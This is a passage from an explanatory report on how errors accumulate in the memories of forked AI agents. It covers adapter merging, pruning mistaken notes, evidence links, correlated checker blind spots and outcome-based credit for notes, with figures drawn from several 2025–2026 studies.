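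The result doesn't depend on n. If we trace two samples back through the generations, the chance in each generation that both came from the same earlier sample is about 1/n, and the chance that one of them was fresh real data is about 2m/n. Both chances are proportional to 1/n, so n cancels, and the probability of reaching fresh data first is 2m/(2m + 1). When that happens, the two samples are as likely to differ as two draws from the real data. One verified sample per generation therefore preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, whether the successor inherits 200 samples or two million.

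Protecting a particular rare item takes far more verified samples. If an item makes up one in 10,000 real samples, a generation with 10,000 verified samples has only a 63 per cent chance of including it. The samples must also be on the same topic as the item. In one simulation, a fixed number of samples preserved about half of the rare items on a topic when every sample concerned that topic, but 7 per cent when the samples were spread over ten topics.

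The diversity formula does not apply directly to notes, which forks copy exactly, but the calculation for rare items is easier to apply. If one task in 500 would reveal that the tests fail because of a slow database, a fork that does 500 new tasks has a 63 per cent chance of doing at least one such task.

### Six generations of merged models

Gilestro also merged models that shared the same frozen language model but had different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights each trained on one kind of task. On easy tasks with a small model, merging three of these specialists gave an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. On hard tasks with a larger model, averaging the adapters only equalled the best specialist, at 0.41. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the one trained for it scored 0.50. Developers could similarly keep forks' memories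 separate and give each task to the fork with the relevant experience.

The longest experiment followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for six generations. Each generation continued training its parent's adapter on one new skill, with some practice on old ones. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so at first each had skills the others lacked. Gilestro merged two adapters by taking a weighted average, with weights chosen using separate validation questions, and ran each rule with three random seeds.

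| Merging rule | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Merge in the first two generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor, three generations back | 0.66 |

Lineages that always merged kept pace for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could refuse merges took an early lead, at 0.68 against 0.60 for those that never merged, but the lead disappeared. They refused 44 per cent of merges at first and eventually refused all of them. Lineages made to stop merging after two generations did just as well, so those with a choice seem to have avoided the collapse by stopping in time rather than by picking the right merges.

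The cause of the collapse is only partly clear. Some skills required the model to answer "yes" or "no" and others "1" or "2" to the same kind of question, and a merged model cannot follow both conventions. But when Gilestro moved the conflicting skills to the first or last two generations, the collapse did not move with them. The adapters also grew older and held more skills with each generation, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of age and number of skills.

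Notes may escape this kind of collapse because one file can hold two contradictory notes, each with its conditions, until someone resolves the contradiction. Averaging weights leaves no separate entries to inspect. The early, temporary gain seems more likely to carry over to notes, because forks can learn the most from each other while they know different things.

In 39 pairs of specialists, Gilestro found that the more often two parents gave different answers to the same questions, the more accuracy their merger tended to lose (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between their weights had no detectable relationship with the loss. Developers could easily put the same questions to two forks before merging their notes, although the forks would agree on any error they had both inherited.

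Merging with an ancestor did much better than merging with another current lineage, though still worse than never merging. Gilestro attributes this to the ancestor sharing all of its descendant's conventions and lacking only what the descendant has learned since. For notes, an old snapshot has another advantage, because it may predate an error that every current fork shares. In the bacterial simulations, DNA from dead cells provided a similar reserve. It helped only if the DNA pool was replaced over a thousand times more slowly than the population, which is unrealistic for bacteria but easy for a developer who keeps old files.

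## Deleting and checking notes

Merging forks or taking a vote among them cannot remove an error that every fork inherited, but someone who recognises the error can delete the note that contains it. Pruning means deleting notes judged wrong, stale or useless. It works inside a single memory, so it keeps the correct notes that selection among forks would discard along with the error.

### Where the load settles

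In Haigh's model an offspring never has fewer mutations than its parent. Pruning breaks that rule. Suppose a memory gains u mistaken notes in each generation, and the agent then deletes a fraction d of all its mistaken notes, old and new. A load of L becomes (1 − d)(L + u), so it stops changing when

L = u(1 − d)/d.

With u = 5 and d = 0.2, the load settles at 20 mistaken notes. In each generation, new errors raise it to 25, and pruning removes a fifth of them, or five. A memory that starts clean holds about 18 mistaken notes after ten generations, compared with 50 without pruning.

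The formula does not contain N, so pruning can stop the accumulation even in a single lineage with no competing forks. Doubling d to 0.4 lowers the settled load to 7.5, while halving u lowers it to 10. A system that discards its guidance after one use has d = 1 and a load of zero.

The load is higher if mistaken notes lead to other mistaken notes, which remain after the original is deleted. With d = 0.2, the load settles at about 33 if each mistaken note leads to 0.1 more per generation, and it grows without limit if each leads to 0.25 or more.

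Errors that nobody detects have d = 0, so they keep accumulating. If one in five new mistaken notes is undetectable, the memory holds about 16 detectable errors and 30 undetectable ones after 30 generations. The pruner also seems to get worse. It removes 16 per cent of the mistaken notes in the first generation but 8 per cent in the thirtieth, because by then most of them are errors it cannot detect.

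### What false alarms cost

Pruners also delete sound notes. Suppose a store holds 1,000 notes, 50 of them mistaken, and a pruner deletes 80 per cent of the mistaken notes and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It removes 40 mistaken notes and 95 sound ones, which leaves 10 mistaken notes among 865. The mistaken share falls from 5 to 1.2 per cent, but 70 per cent of the deleted notes were sound. This pass is worthwhile only if a mistaken note does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a sound note does good. A second pass with the same error rates would do worse, deleting nearly 11 sound notes for each mistaken one.

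If this pruner runs in every generation, a sound note has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten generations and a 4 per cent chance of lasting thirty. A lineage could then lose its true notes for good while its error count looks excellent. Keeping the deleted text somewhere makes a false alarm reversible. The memory layer mem0 does so, according to *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which found that version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. (Its concern is privacy, for which this is a fault.)

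*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured how the two kinds of mistake affect accuracy. The test questions were about facts that change, such as where a user lives, and a filter left out every fact labelled as out of date. Filtering raised accuracy by 18.6 to 23.0 percentage points across three models when the labels were correct, but lowered it by about 18 points when half the labels were corrupted.

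Vinayaka then corrupted labels in one direction at a time, at a rate of 40 per cent, using Claude Haiku 4.5. When the filter wrongly kept outdated facts, it still gained 10.7 points over no filtering. When it wrongly dropped current facts, it lost 3.3 points. The questions were written from templates, and each filtering decision affected only one answer, whereas a note deleted from memory is missing from every later task.

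Keeping every fact and only labelling it was not necessarily safer. With the most heavily corrupted labels, GPT-4o-mini scored 11.8 points lower than it did with the same facts unlabelled.

Deleting whole entries can remove a correction along with the error. In *Let Them Sleep*, Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues (2026) gave one filter perfect knowledge of which values were out of date. It scored 88.4 per cent on questions about changing facts, while a language model that read the question before filtering scored 92.5 per cent. The first filter had removed every document containing an old value, including the document that announced the new one.

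### Rules for adding and deleting records

The most detailed comparison of such rules is by Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), AgentDriver plans a car's path (2,000 tasks), and the CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic (1,200 tasks). Each run followed a single memory, without forks. The memory stored past tasks with the agent's outputs, so it was closer to a raw record than to a set of lessons.

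All three agents showed what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. When a retrieved task closely resembled the current one, the agent's new output tended to resemble the stored output. Such an agent repeats bad solutions as well as good ones, so it matters a great deal which outputs enter the memory.

The researchers compared a fixed set of correct examples with three rules for adding new records. One rule added everything. A coarse rule added an output if a language model approved it. A strict rule, standing in for a human reviewer, added an output only if it matched the known answer or, for AgentDriver, came close enough to the correct path. They then combined the coarse and strict rules with three ways of deleting records:

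- **Disuse:** delete a record if the agent has retrieved it at most once (never, for EHRAgent) in the last 200 or 300 tasks.
- **Track record:** delete a record if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and did badly on average in those tasks.
- **Both:** apply the two rules together. The paper's formula requires a record to fail both tests, but the resulting memories are so small that failing either must have been enough.

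The table gives success rates, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Addition and deletion | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed correct examples | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Coarse, disuse | 30.3% (379) | 36.4% (426) | 59.6% (163) |
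| Coarse, track record | 32.0% (1,818) | 34.0% (1,019) | 53.1% (1,115) |
| Coarse, both | 29.5% (377) | 35.6% (372) | 53.8% (160) |
| Strict, no deletion | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
| Strict, disuse | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Strict, track record | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Strict, both | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting notes for disuse shrank the memory by 60 to 85 per cent and never lowered an agent's score by more than 1.5 points. The effect of deleting notes with poor track records depended on the evaluator. With the strict evaluator, it improved all three agents' scores, but with the coarse one, it lowered the CIC-IoT Agent's score by 7.6 points. The same evaluator decided which notes to admit and which to delete, so its misjudgements affected both decisions. Deployed agents seldom have an answer key, so the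 results with the coarse evaluator are the better guide to practice.

Track-record deletion worked partly by removing records of tasks that looked similar to the current one but called for a different answer. Xiong and colleagues call the use of such records misaligned experience replay. When they capped EHRAgent's memory at its initial size of 100 records, the agent still did better with selective addition and deletion than with the fixed examples, which is encouraging for agents with little room for notes.

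To estimate the damage from stored errors, the researchers reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved records but replaced the stored outputs with correct paths. Under every addition rule, the original agent did worse at first than the error-free version. The gap widened when the agent added everything or used the coarse rule, but it narrowed under the strict rule, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent had overtaken the error-free version.

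Error reproduction should widen the gap, but the gap could also widen without any inheritance of error. As a memory grows, it provides closer matches, so an agent that follows its examples will gain more from correct ones and lose more from wrong ones.

Later work has mostly tried to make better use of imperfect evaluators. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate each finished task on completion, evidence, valid execution and generality. Notes from the task become active only if the score and confidence exceed set levels. The ratings stay attached to each note and influence whether the system retrieves, merges or archives it. In all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, this did better than using the ratings only when notes enter memory.

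Pruning may also make no difference while a store is small. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) tried three filters on a store of a few hundred past episodes, and success on the ALFWorld household tasks went from 40.0 to 40.4 per cent.

### Links from notes to their evidence

A pruner that sees only the note "Integration tests are flaky" has little basis for deciding whether to delete it. A link from the note to agent A's log would let the pruner check the evidence.

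*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, a memory system built around links of this kind. Each note links to a summary of why a past run succeeded or failed, and to that run's unedited log. The agent starts a task with all the notes in view. It is instructed to open the linked run if a note lacks detail, contradicts another note or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

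They first examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved three times out of three without memory. The failures came from five memory systems, including their own. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, traced 52 per cent of the failures to a note the agent had followed.

| What the judge found | Failures |
|---|---|
| The note was wrong | 70 |
| The note was valid but did not apply to the task | 41 |
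| The agent misused a valid note | 45 |
| The agent followed one note when a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any note | 171 |

According to one incorrect note, a household task was complete once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The log on which the note was based contradicted this, and an agent that followed the note failed a task it could otherwise solve.

WikiTrace averaged 90.2 across eight sets of test tasks, compared with 87.0 for the same notes without links and 79.5 for the agent without memory. Lee and colleagues also measured regressions, meaning failures on tasks that the agent usually solves without memory. The rate was 6.5 per cent with unlinked notes and 4.5 per cent with links. When they reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the same tasks, so much of what looks like harm from memory is ordinary variation between runs.

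The links may not explain all of the improvement, because the agent with unlinked notes also lacked the instruction to check them. In the three text-based benchmarks, WikiTrace beat that agent by 0.6 to 12.4 points even in runs where it opened no log, and in those runs WikiTrace reported relying on 19 to 28 per cent fewer notes. A warning to be selective may account for part of the improvement. When WikiTrace did open a log, it changed its plan in 43 per cent of runs. With checking, each task cost only 1.17 times as much as with unlinked notes.

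WikiTrace built each memory once, from 38 to 54 training tasks, and never changed it. The experiment therefore shows that links help an agent use a flawed memory, but not whether they keep a memory sound over many generations.

GitHub (2026) describes a memory deployed in its coding assistant, Copilot, in which each note about a repository cites the lines of code that support it. The agent rereads those lines before it relies on the note, and its instructions encourage it to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it. Checking against the current code can catch notes that have gone stale, which checking against an old log cannot. When GitHub planted false notes that contradicted the code, the agents corrected them in every test case. However, the planted notes cited irrelevant or non-existent lines, and a false note with a plausible citation would be harder to catch.

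A Hermes-type clone could follow links to its predecessor's logs only if the developers kept those logs in an archive that all the forks could read.

Citations are also often incomplete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) checked 400 memory entries against the conversations behind them. Of the entries that their own citations didn't support, nearly 60 per cent had support elsewhere in the conversation history. A pruner that looked only at the citations would have deleted many true notes. Between 17 and 21 per cent of all entries remained unsupported after the wider search. Some of these combined true facts into an unsupported claim. For example, a user gets a new job and moves to Boston, and the note says the user moved because of the job.

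### Checkers with the same blind spots

Language models do most of this checking, and they often accept unsupported entries. Liu and Zhao's three verification models accepted 59 to 89 per cent of such entries. On 391 entries with settled labels, Qwen3-30B-A3B in its best setting rejected about 18 of the 78 unsupported entries and about 29 of the 313 supported ones.

Checking one's own work is harder still. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error in their own output uncorrected but correct the same error when it comes from outside. It measured this blind spot at 64.5 per cent on average. Reviewing the work in a new session might help, since the work then arrives as outside text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this explanation for the benefit of separate sessions but does not test it directly. A fork reading its predecessor's notes is in a similar position,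 so it might check them better than the agent that wrote them.

But a fork with the same weights tends to misread evidence in the same way, so every generation of successors may accept agent A's note. The formula for the settled load assumes that each pruning pass has a fresh chance of catching an old error, but d is zero for an error that the model consistently accepts.

Having a different model check the notes is a partial remedy, because different models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent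 judges.

The same correlation would make a pair of pruners less effective. If each misses 20 per cent of mistaken notes, 4 per cent get past both when their misses are independent, and 13 per cent when the correlation is 0.56. Evidence from outside the model, such as a fresh run of the integration tests, avoids this problem and plays much the same role as immigration into an isolated population.

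### Judging a note by results

Outcomes are outside evidence too, but they are weak evidence about any single note. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) studied agents that manage investments and credit each note with the returns of the decisions that used it. This credit correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the performance of a simple equal-weight portfolio, and hardly at all with what the note had changed.

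The proposed remedy is to draft the same decision eight times, with different subsets of the four retrieved notes, and compare the drafts that had a given note with those that did not. Suppose the drafts with the note gain 5.1 per cent in a good month and the others gain 4.9, while in a bad month they lose 3.9 and 4.1 per cent respectively. Ordinary credit assignment would score the note +5.1 in the good month and −3.9 in the bad one, while the comparison scores it +0.2 in both. The method needs eight times as many model calls, and a note's effect can still be too small to detect. On one benchmark, the notes had a detectable effect in only two to four of 56 months, about what chance alone would produce.

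Wu and colleagues think that judging notes by outcomes works better in fields such as coding, where success reflects the agent's own choices. Even there, a hard task can make every note involved look bad, as a falling market does. Chauhan and colleagues' system, which deletes past episodes after drawing rules from them, raised accuracy on long conversations by 7.6 points on average. But in one difficult conversation it deleted 43 per cent of its store and scored 19.5 points lower than an agent that deleted nothing. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure must have caused it.

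Small samples make this worse. For EHRAgent, the strict track-record rule deleted a record if 70 per cent or fewer of the tasks that used it succeeded. A record whose tasks succeed 80 per cent of the time in the long run has a 26 per cent chance of falling below that threshold after five uses. Testing a note by removing it can also mislead. *MemCredit* (2026) points out that if two notes contain the same necessary fact, removing either one alone may change nothing, and a pruner that acts on both results deletes the fact.

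### Rarely used notes and growing archives

Deleting unused notes doesn't require judging whether they are true, so it can remove mistaken notes that no checker would recognise. But it can also remove notes that are needed only rarely. GitHub automatically deletes any Copilot memory that goes unused for 28 days, though validated use may restart the 28-day period. A note that an agent needs once a quarter, at random times, has a 73 per cent chance of going unused for its first 28 days. The shop's procedure for restoring the customer database from a backup might be such a note.

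Such a loss would barely change average scores, so the small drop in performance when Xiong and colleagues deleted notes for disuse is only partly reassuring. The developers could exempt notes whose absence would be disastrous, but someone would have to identify them in advance. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes the same difficulty within a single task, where a retrieval that seems useless at step 5 may prove critical at step 25.

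Raw records protect against many of these mistakes, because an agent can use them to recover a deleted note or recheck a doubtful one. But the archive grows for as long as the lineage works, and an agent can read only a little of it at a time. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' tests, an agent that kept everything ended with 675 entries and retrieved five of them for each question. Their own system stayed near 472 entries by deleting episodes once it had drawn a rule from them, which also destroyed the evidence for checking the rule.

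Developers could instead keep only the logs that current notes cite. A memory with 15 notes and one cited log per note would need 15 logs, however many generations the lineage lasted. But the discarded logs may contain the only support for a true note whose citations are incomplete, and Liu and Zhao found many such notes.
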